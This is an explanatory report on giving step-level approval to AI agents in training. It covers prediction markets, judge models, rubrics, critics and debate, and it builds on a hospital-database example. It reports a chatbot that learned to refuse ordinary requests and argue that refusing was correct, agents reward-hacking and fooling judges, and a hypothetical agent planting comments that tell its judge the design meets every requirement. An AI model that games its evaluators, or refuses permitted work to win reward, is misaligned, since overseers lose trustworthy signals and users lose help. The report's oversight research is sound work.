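*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can pay traders without knowing the outcome. Traders report probabilities one at a time, each seeing the earlier reports. After each report, the market has a fixed chance of ending. A 10% chance gives ten reports on average. When the market ends, it pays all but a few traders according to how close their forecasts were to the final one.

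The payment uses the logarithmic version of a proper scoring rule. With a final forecast of f, a trader who reported q gets a score of

f·ln(q) + (1 − f)·ln(1 − q)

The last trader has seen everyone else's reports and may know something more, so the final forecast can stand in for the truth. If that forecast is 70%, a report of 60% scores −0.63 and a report of 20% scores −1.19. Since nobody knows who will be last, traders do best to report honestly, provided the theory's assumptions hold.

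One of those assumptions, a common prior, is demanding. It means that all traders would give the same probability if they had the same information, and *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that such markets need it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* is more sceptical. It compares markets that settle on their own prices to a bubble with no underlying value, and it doesn't count the replication market as evidence in their favour, because the traders in that market expected to be paid according to real results.

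At step 40, a self-settling market would produce a verdict within days. But it would pay traders for predicting what later traders think, so they wouldn't lose money on a mistake they all share. If the agent's explanation convinced everyone that the hospital has no use for old dates, they would be paid for agreeing, even if the hospital does need them. The developer could reduce this risk by settling a random fraction of markets with a full research project. Traders wouldn't know which ones, so they would have a reason to consider what an investigation might find.

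### What the predictor is paid to predict

Farquhar and colleagues warn that a developer who hands a judgement to a more powerful predictor faces a *principal-agent problem*, the economics term for the problem of relying on another party with different aims and better information. In their loan environment, traders might notice that the rewritten application secretly reveals the applicant's nationality. They would correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price. The developer would then turn that price into approval and train the agent to keep hiding nationality in its text, without learning why the price was high.

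The traders in this example have done nothing wrong, since the contract asked them to predict reward. How a contract settles therefore matters as much as how well traders forecast. For the overwriting design, the likely prices are very different:

| What settles the contract | Likely price |
|---|---|
| The system passes the final tests | High, since simple designs usually pass |
| Hospital staff are satisfied after three months | High, if no report is due by then |
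| The hospital files its first waiting-time report on time | Low, if traders know the rules |
| After a year, an independent team investigates and approves of the step | Low, if traders expect the team to find the fault |

Only the last contract could cover problems nobody has thought to name, but it is the slowest and most expensive. Well-informed traders will also bet on approval if they expect a hack to fool the investigators.

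A reader of the post by Farquhar and colleagues objected that markets are often impossible to interpret, so a strategy could get a high price even if no single person understands it. The MONA team agreed that with a prediction market, one can no longer say that individual humans understand the agent's strategy. This removes much of MONA's appeal, because the method is supposed to reward only plans that make sense to a human overseer. The developer could ask traders for written reasons and have an engineer rate the step using both the reasons and the price. However, a trader who profits from secret knowledge has little incentive to explain it before the market closes.

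A research team can explain its reasons in the report. If it writes "this design will pass because none of the tests reschedules an appointment", the developer can see the hack and refuse to reward it. But the team may give the answer the client seems to want in the hope of another contract, or recommend more research because it sells research. Paying a fixed fee whatever the verdict removes part of this pressure. The developer can also test the team by including a few designs with known flaws among the commissions, though each test costs about as much as thirty half-day reviews.

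## Evaluation by AI models

A judge model needs seconds or minutes to evaluate the database design at step 40, whereas a research team would need about two weeks. Each verdict costs cents or dollars, so a developer could afford one for every step of every attempt. The simplest judge models return a number from a single call. The most elaborate are agents that can open the files and test the design, much as the engineer did in her half-day.

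### A single score

In the simplest form, the judge model receives the hospital's request, the record of the job so far, the proposed step and a scoring scale, and returns a number. *SaaSBench* (2026), a test of agents that build business software, uses such a judge. For each criterion that needs judgement, a program collects one piece of evidence, such as a list of the agent's files or a screenshot of a web page. It sends the evidence and the criterion to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which returns a score and a brief explanation.

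These verdicts cost very little on short texts. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND had GPT-4.1 grade 47 school essays in 10 seconds for $0.19, or 0.4 cents an essay. The record before step 40 is much longer, at about 80,000 tokens. *PaperBench*, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, gives a closer guide to the price of judging it. The paper tests whether agents can reproduce AI research, and its AI judge read about 120,000 tokens per verdict, for about 16 cents. At this price, judging all 300 steps in each of a group's 16 attempts would cost about $770, compared with $1.6 million to $3.8 million for engineers. The real figure would be higher, because later steps have longer records.

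Training can also use the judge's uncertainty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had judge models score chatbot answers from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of all ten scores, weighted by the probability p that the judge gave to each:

reward = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 9·p(9)

If the judge assigns a 70% probability to a score of 3 and 30% to a score of 4, the reward is 3.3. Another design might also have 3 as its most likely score but get a reward of 2.8, so the reward still distinguishes the two designs during training.

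### Reasoning before scoring

A reasoning judge gets the same material but writes out an analysis before giving a score. At step 40, it might trace what happens to a booking when a patient reschedules. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three versions of a small judge, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a larger one with short, medium or long reasoning. They measured agreement with the larger judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. *PlaylistEval* (2026) varied the reasoning of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as a judge of very long videos.

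| Judge | Output per verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, short reasoning | 43 tokens | Agreement of 79.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, medium | 200 tokens | Agreement of 86.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, long | 982 tokens | Agreement of 89.3 |
| Gemini, minimal reasoning | 364 tokens | 51.7% right |
| Gemini, low | 1,035 tokens | 59.2% right |
| Gemini, high | 1,948 tokens | 59.7% right |

In both cases, a little reasoning helped a lot and further reasoning helped much less. The video judge still did worse than people, which *PlaylistEval* attributes to difficulty finding the relevant evidence. A judge of a 300-step job may have the same difficulty, and more reasoning helps little if the judge overlooks the line of code that deletes the old date.

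How much reasoning helps a judge also depends on the kind of task. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared small models' verdicts with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where the judge has to check intermediate steps. It made little difference on safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes made verdicts worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. They propose training a separate model to decide which cases to send to a reasoning judge within a fixed budget. In the hospital job, that model might send the database design to the reasoning judge and have routine page edits scored quickly without it.

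Reasoning may not help a judge that already has the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models hard exam questions, a candidate answer to each and the correct solution. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and raising their reasoning effort from low to medium changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency. The accuracy figure is partly circular, because the researchers counted the judges' own verdict as correct on the 553 of 600 questions where at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed.

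Reasoning judges also need a lot of hardware. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train a model and another 32 to run its judge. A training run of 1,200 updates took about 120 hours.

### Repeated scores and panels

A developer can ask for several scores and average them. This reduces errors that vary from one score to the next, but not errors that the scores share. If each score has a typical error of σ and the errors of any two scores have a correlation of ρ, the average of n scores has a typical error of

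σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When errors are independent, averaging ten scores cuts the typical error by 68%. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten scores cuts it by only 26%, and averaging a thousand cuts it by only 29%. Ten scores cost ten times as much as one but take no longer if the calls run at the same time.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports how GPT-4o-mini graded open-ended answers to health questions, where a perfect answer scores 1. Compared with two stronger judges, it had a typical error of 0.24 on a single answer but an average error of only −0.015, so its errors largely cancelled out across many answers. Having it grade the same answer again would have helped much less, because the researchers used a setting at which a model gives almost the same reply every time.

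Different models are less likely than copies of one model to make the same mistakes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a panel of three judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If they disagree on any label, a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, decides. This costs at least three times as much as one judge, but the developer can use the disagreements to find steps that might be worth an engineer's time.

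Some panels of judge models provide less of a check than they seem to. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports that an early version of its checking process required three judge models to approve each test question. Two of them approved 99% and 92% of the questions, while the third approved 36%, so in practice the third judge decided. The developers then tested ten candidate judges on questions containing planted errors. Every competent candidate caught all the errors, and the judges disagreed only on subjective matters, such as whether a question was interesting.

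### PaperBench's rubrics and judge

A judge can also mark each criterion of a rubric separately. In PaperBench, an early large example, agents had to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt.

Starace and colleagues spent several weeks on the rubric for each paper, working with one of its authors. Each rubric is a tree with the paper's main results at the top, which divide into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge model passes or fails only these smallest requirements, of which there are 8,316 across the 20 papers. Every larger requirement gets the weighted average of the scores below it.

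For the hospital's database, suppose "handles bookings correctly" has a weight of 3 and "easy to maintain" a weight of 1. The bookings criterion divides into "keeps original dates", with a weight of 2, and "prevents double bookings", with a weight of 1. The overwriting design fails only on dates, so it gets 1/3 for bookings and 1 for maintenance. Its total is (3 × 1/3 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.5.

To check a requirement, PaperBench's judge reads the paper, the rubric (which the agent never sees) and the ten files it has ranked as most relevant. Some requirements cover the code itself, while others cover whether it runs or whether its results match the paper's. Before grading, software runs the agent's code on a clean machine, which helps separate real results from numbers the agent typed in.

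The researchers tested several judge models against human grades on attempts at five papers. They scored each judge by F1, which reflects both how often its verdicts are right and how many of the true passes and failures it finds, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Judge model | F1 score | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.49 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
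| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The researchers chose o3-mini as the judge because o1 cost more than twelve times as much and was barely more accurate. They considered o3-mini a reasonable substitute for a human grader, though less accurate than an expert. They did not test it on deliberately misleading submissions but left that for later work.

### RAND's comparison of grading methods

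PaperBench divided its grading into hundreds of small decisions. Dev and colleagues tested whether this kind of structure improves a judge. They compared five grading methods on four sets of work that experts had already scored: school essays, chatbot replies to harmful requests, answers to specialist biology questions, and records of agents carrying out a biology task.

The simplest method put the experts' rubric and the work into a single call. Another had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first. Two methods split up the rubric. One checked each item on a list in a separate call, and the other turned broad criteria into a weighted tree. The fifth used software to search for the wording that gave the most accurate scores on artificial examples. The table gives the average gap between GPT-4.1's score and the experts', as a share of the scale.

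| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | Agent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| Split rubric | 13.6% | 23.5% | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Tuned wording | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

The plain rubric had the smallest error on three of the four sets. On the essays, the rewritten rubric did slightly better, but the difference was well within the margin of error. RAND's summary reports that the plain rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the comparison is with weaker judge models using the same kind of rubric, not with the more complex methods.

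As Dev and colleagues suggest, the tuned wording probably failed because it fit the artificial examples too closely. Four different models with tuned wording all had an error of 18.8% on the agent records, so the wording may have led them to give nearly the same score whatever the agent did.

Splitting the rubric helped some smaller models. When Claude 3.5 Haiku checked biology answers one item at a time, its error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. Checking items separately also became more accurate as rubrics got longer, although few questions had long rubrics. PaperBench has hundreds of requirements per paper, so the RAND results don't show that its judge should check them all in one call.

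Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models because of their cost, speed and hard-to-reproduce answers. They also compared GPT-4.1 with three non-experts in each of two subjects. GPT-4.1 matched the experts' scores more closely than the non-experts did on essays and about as closely on biology, at roughly 1/1,500 of the cost. This is a good reason to prefer a judge model to an untrained reviewer, but not evidence that the model could replace the database engineer.

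### Rubric scores as rewards

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used PaperBench-style grading to train an agent. Writing rubrics by hand would have taken far too long, so another agent wrote them from published papers and their official code. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the trained agent's attempts against these rubrics, and the grades served as rewards. The final test used PaperBench's human-written rubrics and its usual judge, o3-mini. Using a different judge in training saved money and avoided training the agent directly against the model that would grade it in the final test.

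The agent first learned to imitate a stronger model's attempts, which raised its PaperBench score from 38.6% to 55.9%. Reinforcement learning with rubric rewards, in stages with longer and longer time limits, then raised it to 62.6%. The second stage also improved results on tasks outside PaperBench:

| Task | Before rubric rewards | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing papers (PaperBench) | 55.9% | 62.6% |
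| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 60.8% | 62.8% |
| Working in a command-line terminal (Terminal-Bench Hard) | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| Software security (SEC-bench) | 5.0% | 7.7% |

The improvement on the terminal tasks is one extra success out of 48. For comparison, the best agent in the original PaperBench study scored 21.0% in April 2025. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 69.8% in the KLong study, though with improved supporting software.

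To check the training judge, Liu, Ma and colleagues graded three other models with both judges. The training judge gave all three higher scores, with 14.6% rather than 13.2% for Qwen3, 33.6% rather than 29.9% for GPT-4.1, and 60.7% rather than 52.3% for GPT-5. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, but even a crude judge could rank three models that far apart. In training, the judge has to rank several attempts by the same agent, which are usually much closer in quality.

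KLong's judge grades the code an agent has produced by the end of an attempt, so its grades are outcome feedback, even though the rubric has many parts.

### Models trained to score steps

A *critic* is a model trained on a collection of finished attempts to score each step. It receives the record so far and the next action and returns a number without writing any text, so each score takes little compute after training.

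*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave the critic information that the agent didn't have. In the main task, an agent wrote a short Python function for a simulated person who revealed the details only when asked. The critic could see the correct function, so it could recognise a useful question before the agent had written any code.

The researchers trained the critic on pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other, so that the actions in the better attempt would have the higher total score. An action's score was how much more probability the trained critic gave its tokens, on average, than an untrained copy did. The agent then proposed 16 actions at each turn and learned to prefer those the critic ranked in the top half.

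| Agent built on Llama 3.1 8B | Functions that passed all tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4% |
| Imitating its successful attempts | 28.2% |
| Learning from whole attempts in pairs | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

SWEET-RL matched GPT-4o on this task. In web-page design, its pages beat GPT-4o's 48.2% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the best alternative method. A critic needs plenty of data. With 3,000 training attempts, SWEET-RL did worse than learning from pairs of whole attempts, and it did better only with 9,000. When an untrained judge model chose between actions instead, its choices often depended on the length and format of a reply rather than on whether the reply would help.

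Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, showed why critics have trouble with long tasks. From the same point in an attempt, they tried several actions and continued from each one several times to see which worked best. Ordinary critics could often rank actions correctly near the end of a task, but their rankings of the earliest actions were close to random.

The researchers' method, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic, which predicts the probability p that the attempt will eventually succeed. The basic credit for an action is the change in this prediction:

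credit = p(after the action) − p(before the action)

An action that lowers the predicted chance of success from 60% to 45% gets a credit of −0.15. SCALE also counts some of the later changes in this prediction, since an action's effects can take several steps to appear. It gives all these credits less weight when the predictions are unreliable, and ignores the credits if the predictions are no better than always predicting the average success rate.

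A 7-billion-parameter model trained with SCALE completed 97.4% of simulated household tasks, 66.5% of simple science tasks and 83.8% of online shopping tasks. These results beat the best competing methods by 2.9, 2.2 and 4.1 percentage points. On tasks that required using everyday apps, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 49.1% when trained with SCALE and 26.7% with ordinary critic training. Another method did slightly better, at 50.4%. The household and science attempts took only about 19 and 13 steps, so it is unclear how well SCALE would work on tasks that take 300 steps.

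Both kinds of critic learn from final outcomes, so they don't provide approval in MONA's sense. In the earlier example, the overwriting design had a 95% chance of passing the hospital's tests, compared with 85% for the other design. An accurate SCALE critic would therefore give the overwriting design 0.10 more credit and reinforce the fault at step 40 more efficiently.

### Judges that run the code

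The most thorough judge is another agent with its own computer. To judge step 40, it would receive a copy of the files, the hospital's request and the reporting rules. It could repeat the engineer's test of moving a booking, then return a verdict with a record of what it did.

PaperBench gives some indication of what a judge gains from running code. A version of the test in which the judge only reads the code cuts the grading cost from $66 to $10 per paper. For attempts by o1, scores on this version and the full one had a correlation of only 0.48. The full version also measures more, so the weak correlation doesn't show how many errors come from reading alone. Still, Starace and colleagues think it is infeasible to fully verify code without running it. They also cite a 2024 study in which agent judges were more accurate than plain judge models on certain tasks. In *PlaylistEval*, however,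 tools improved the video judge's accuracy only marginally.

Running an agent judge can cost as much as running the agent it judges. In early 2025, a 12-hour PaperBench attempt with o1 cost about $400, or $33 an hour. At that rate, a half-hour investigation of one step would cost about $17. Investigating every step in a group of 16 attempts would cost about $80,000, roughly a hundred times as much as a 16-cent verdict on each step.

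An agent judge must keep to the same limits on testing as a research team for its verdict to count as approval. It should also run the agent's files in isolation, because they may contain code or text that interferes with the judge.

### Favouritism and leniency

Earlier studies reviewed by Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judge models can be biased toward longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own output. A developer who uses one family of models for both the agent and the judge might therefore train on inflated scores.

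Some of this bias cancels out under DeepSeek's formula. If the judge adds 0.1 to the scores of all 16 attempts because they come from a familiar model, the group's mean also rises by 0.1 and every advantage stays the same. But if some attempts sound more like the judge than others, training will reinforce that style. The bias also distorts comparisons between the agent's work and a person's.

The usual remedy is to use a panel of different models as judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite work by Verga and colleagues (2024), in which a panel of smaller, more varied judges agreed better with people than a single judge did. The panel also showed less self-preference and cost substantially less.

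Leniency varies even more between models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define it as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepts a wrong answer. Changing the model shifted leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, even when accuracy was similar. More detailed instructions lowered it by 28.9 points. The developer should therefore check whether a judge's mistakes are mostly accepting wrong answers, which rewards bad steps, or rejecting correct ones, which discourages good steps.

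### Errors that the judge and agent share

If neither the agent nor the judge knows that hospitals report waiting times, the agent may choose the overwriting design and the judge may approve it. More reasoning or repeated scores from the same model might not help. A panel of different models can also lack this knowledge, because the models may have learned from much the same text.

Giving the judge better information is a more direct remedy. When Zhou and colleagues stopped giving the critic the correct function, the agent's success rate fell from 40.4% to 31.2%. The agent reached 34.4% by learning from whole attempts without any critic, so a critic without the right information can be worse than none.

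*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* also found that AI graders agreed much more closely on questions with a fixed solution than on questions without one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict on 2,370 of 2,373 answers to exam questions with a fixed solution, but the correlation between their scores on the open-ended health answers was only 0.78. Database designs are more like the health answers, because there is no single correct design.

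For the hospital job, the developer could give the judge the official reporting rules and a list of records that the hospital has to keep. The agent wouldn't need this list, as long as it could find the same facts by asking or searching. It would then have a reason to learn to look for reporting rules before it designs a database. But if the rules omit something the hospital will need, the judge will miss it too.

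### Agents that learn to please the judge

Judge models can be fooled much as human reviewers can. Liu, Yu and colleagues studied this with chatbots rather than agents on long tasks. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the true evaluator and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then trained chatbots on the smaller judges' scores and checked the chatbots' answers with the large model.

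With judges that didn't reason, the chatbots' scores from the training judge kept rising while their scores from the large model eventually fell. With reasoning judges, both scores rose, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that one chatbot had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text arguing that refusing was correct. Both the small training judge and the large model gave these answers high scores. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this chatbot's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons.

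The researchers tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| A larger judge without reasoning | The chatbot reached a higher peak and began reward hacking later, but still did it |
| A penalty for moving far from the original chatbot | Did not prevent reward hacking |
| Rubrics written by the large model | The judge's agreement rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but reward hacking continued |
| A judge trained on the large model's reasoning | The chatbot learned to fool the large model too |
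| Instructions warning the large model about the trick | It still failed to detect the trick |

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers also poorly predicted the results of training with it. Two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges had agreement scores of 85.1 and 85.9. Chatbots trained with the first fooled only that judge, while chatbots trained with the second also fooled the large model. A fixed test contains few of the strange answers that a model discovers when rewarded for them.

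An agent at step 40 could try something similar by telling the judge, in comments in its files, that the design meets every requirement. MONA wouldn't prevent this, because the whole trick happens within one step. A separate judge for the final test, like KLong's, may reveal that an agent has learned to exploit the training judge. But the results with GPT-4.1 show that a trick can work on more than one judge, so a person should read a sample of the highest-scoring steps.

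The developer can also look for weaknesses in the judge before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes an audit that measures how often the judge wrongly accepts each kind of bad answer and how often the untrained agent produces it. The audit measures both because training can reinforce a bad answer only if the agent produces it and the judge rewards it. Suppose the judge accepts one trick 90% of the time, but the agent tries it once in 100,000 attempts. The judge accepts unsupported claims of success only 5% of the time, but the agent makes them in one of every 50 attempts. The judge would then reward unsupported claims about a hundred times as often as the trick, so the developer should fix that weakness first.

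An audit of the untrained agent can miss tricks that appear later. In the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the scores that the large model gave the chatbots rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then shot up, probably because the chatbots had found an effective trick. The developer therefore needs to repeat the audit during training, and to stop and read the agent's output if the judge's scores suddenly jump.

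## People and AI models judging together

An engineer who reviews step 40 spends most of her half-day reading and searching. A judge model can do both in minutes, but an agent can learn to fool it. A developer can combine the two by having models look for problems and the engineer decide whether they are real. The models might answer her questions, write a list of faults, argue against each other or split the decision into parts small enough to check.

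### Questioning an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest arrangement, in which a person chats with a model and then gives an answer. It used two tasks that experts can do but that neither the model nor an ordinary person does reliably. One used multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects. The other asked about a story of about 5,000 words and gave people five minutes, though reading the story normally takes 15 to 30. Four people answered 100 questions on each task with the model's help and another 100 without it.

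| | Exam: accuracy | Exam: confidence | Story: accuracy | Story: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 54% | 48.6% | 38% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | – | 66.9% | – |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 80% | 76.8% | 75% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | – | 93.5% | – |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. The researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each task, so the results don't show how the model's help affects someone who already outperforms it.

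On the exam questions, help raised confidence by 26 points but accuracy by only 18. The average gap between how sure people were and how often they were right grew from 6 to 12 points. When the four people's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. On the stories, this gap shrank from 17 points to 7. One likely reason is that people could ask for a quotation and find it in the story, but on the exam they had little way to check a confident false statement.

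Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI system's explanations made people trust it too much and harmed their joint performance. People also did worse when they saw the system's answer before trying the problem themselves.

Some of the participants' habits would be useful in a review of step 40. They asked the model for single facts before asking about the whole question, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. The engineer could likewise ask which lines of code change the booking date before she asks whether the design is sound. But the participants learned when to distrust the model because they saw the correct answer after every question, and nobody can tell the engineer that evening whether she was right.

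### Written critiques

A model can also read the work first and give the engineer a list of faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to do this for code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would be rated highly. Each comment in a critique quotes the code it refers to, so the reader knows where to look.

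CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They had a median of five years' experience with Python but sometimes didn't know the software library involved. The researchers think it would be possible to find people who could beat CriticGPT. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

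They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had marked "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, second reviewers who saw the critique judged that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second reviewers did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference comes from selection, since the critic had picked out the answers in the first group. Developers can also use this selection to decide which approved steps to review again.

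The critic invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Its longer lists included more real bugs but also more invented ones. When contractors edited the critic's list, their reviews were more thorough than those they wrote alone and had fewer invented bugs than the critic's. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. An engineer who starts from such a list may therefore miss whatever the critic missed, so she should write down her own concerns before opening it.

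The programs were short and fit in a single file, unlike the hospital's system. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training on the assisted reviews produces a better model. They warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce others, which could harm training if consistent.

### A debate over step 40

When a critique comes from only one model, the engineer may struggle to tell a serious fault from an invented one. In a debate, a second model has an incentive to expose the first one's mistakes. A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues proposed using debates to produce approval. At step 40, the proposal might work as follows.

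The agent suggests both the overwriting design and the one that keeps every change. Two models then debate, each defending the design the developer assigned to it. The model defending the overwriting design argues that it is simpler and that the hospital has only two technicians to maintain it. Its opponent replies that moving an appointment erases the original date, and quotes the paragraph of the reporting rules that requires this date. The first model answers that the system's log still holds the old dates. The opponent then quotes a line in the settings file that deletes log entries after 30 days. Instead of reading 60,000 words, the engineer checks these two short passages in the rules and the settings file, then chooses the design that keeps every change.

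Under the proposal, the person judging considers both how much each step helps and how well she understands it. If one candidate makes a leap she can't follow, she should rank it below one that reaches the same conclusion more slowly, even if the leap is correct.

The engineer's choices then train a judge model to predict which step she would pick. The debaters earn rewards for convincing the judge model, and another model, trained on the judge model's scores, provides the agent's approval. All of them keep learning while the engineer keeps deciding new cases. She never sees most steps, so the quality of the approval depends on how well the judge model predicts her choices.

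As with any source of approval, the debaters must not see what the agent did next. The contributor suggested using copies of the agent as debaters and judge, unless the developer fears they would collude. Copies also share gaps in knowledge, so both debaters might fail to mention the waiting-time reports. Shah thought debate was unnecessary for agents weaker than people, because an ordinary human or AI evaluator would be enough.

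### Experiments with two debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the judges were not allowed to read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo had the story and argued for different answers over three rounds, limited to 900 words in total. Software marked the quotations that actually appeared in the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

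| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge would find most convincing. This made AI judges less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate in debates, where better arguments helped the side with the right answer more. This is the most encouraging result for training, because training also pushes models towards whatever convinces the judge.

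When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason, in 67% of cases, was that the model defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations. At step 40, the model defending the better design could lose the same way if it didn't find the reporting rule. AI judges became less accurate without quotations, because a model defending a wrong answer could more easily make things up. A debate about a database therefore needs something like the quotation checker, such as a tool that runs a test booking and shows both sides the result.

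Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, using only AI judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but a judge who could read the text did better still. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped little or not at all.

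Much of the advantage in these experiments therefore comes from finding evidence for someone who lacks it. An engineer with access to every file but only half an hour to read them is in a similar position, and should benefit more from a debate than one with time to read everything.

Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to an agent defending its own design. A single adviser convinced the judges equally well whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the choice, judges were much better at noticing a wrong one, though somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

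### Newer tests of critics and judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops the rule that someone must defend a bad answer. A strong model proposes a solution, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model gives the verdict. The critic can also object when both options are bad, such as two poor database designs, which avoids a weakness of choosing between two steps.

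They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. For three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For the other two, it made no significant difference. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right ones as before. In training, this would mean fewer rewards for bad steps.

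The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. A developer can test for both conditions before training, using a sample of steps with known faults, but the rule is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one critique gave most of the benefit with less work.

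In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. The researchers designed the test so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

| Who judged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
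| People, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people voting after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people significantly, but their accuracy of 57.6% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Weighted voting in groups worked better. The changes for the adviser and for Claude Sonnet 4 were not statistically significant. In the study by Khan and colleagues, software could check quotations against a text hidden from the judges. The people in this study had no such check, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

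The models in those experiments were only instructed to debate, but Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trained models through debate. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The other found less reward hacking than with ordinary AI feedback.

None of the experiments described here had people judge single steps of a long agent task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, says it is too early to rank debate against other forms of oversight for agents in real use. It notes that open-ended work often lacks steps with checkable answers.

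### Time per judgement

Judges in the study by Khan and colleagues spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, or roughly nine minutes each. Reading one of the stories takes about two or three times as long. In earlier work, people who had read the stories answered 89% of similar questions correctly, so debate came close to that accuracy in less time, though Khan and colleagues expected readers to do somewhat better than 89% on the questions selected for their study.

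At step 40, the saving could be larger because there is more to read. A 900-word debate takes about four minutes to read. If the engineer then spends ten minutes checking each of three disputed facts, she finishes in about 35 minutes instead of four hours. At the earlier price of $340 to $800 for half a day, the verdict would cost about $50 to $120 plus the models' fees. Nobody has measured whether this verdict would be as accurate as the half-day review.

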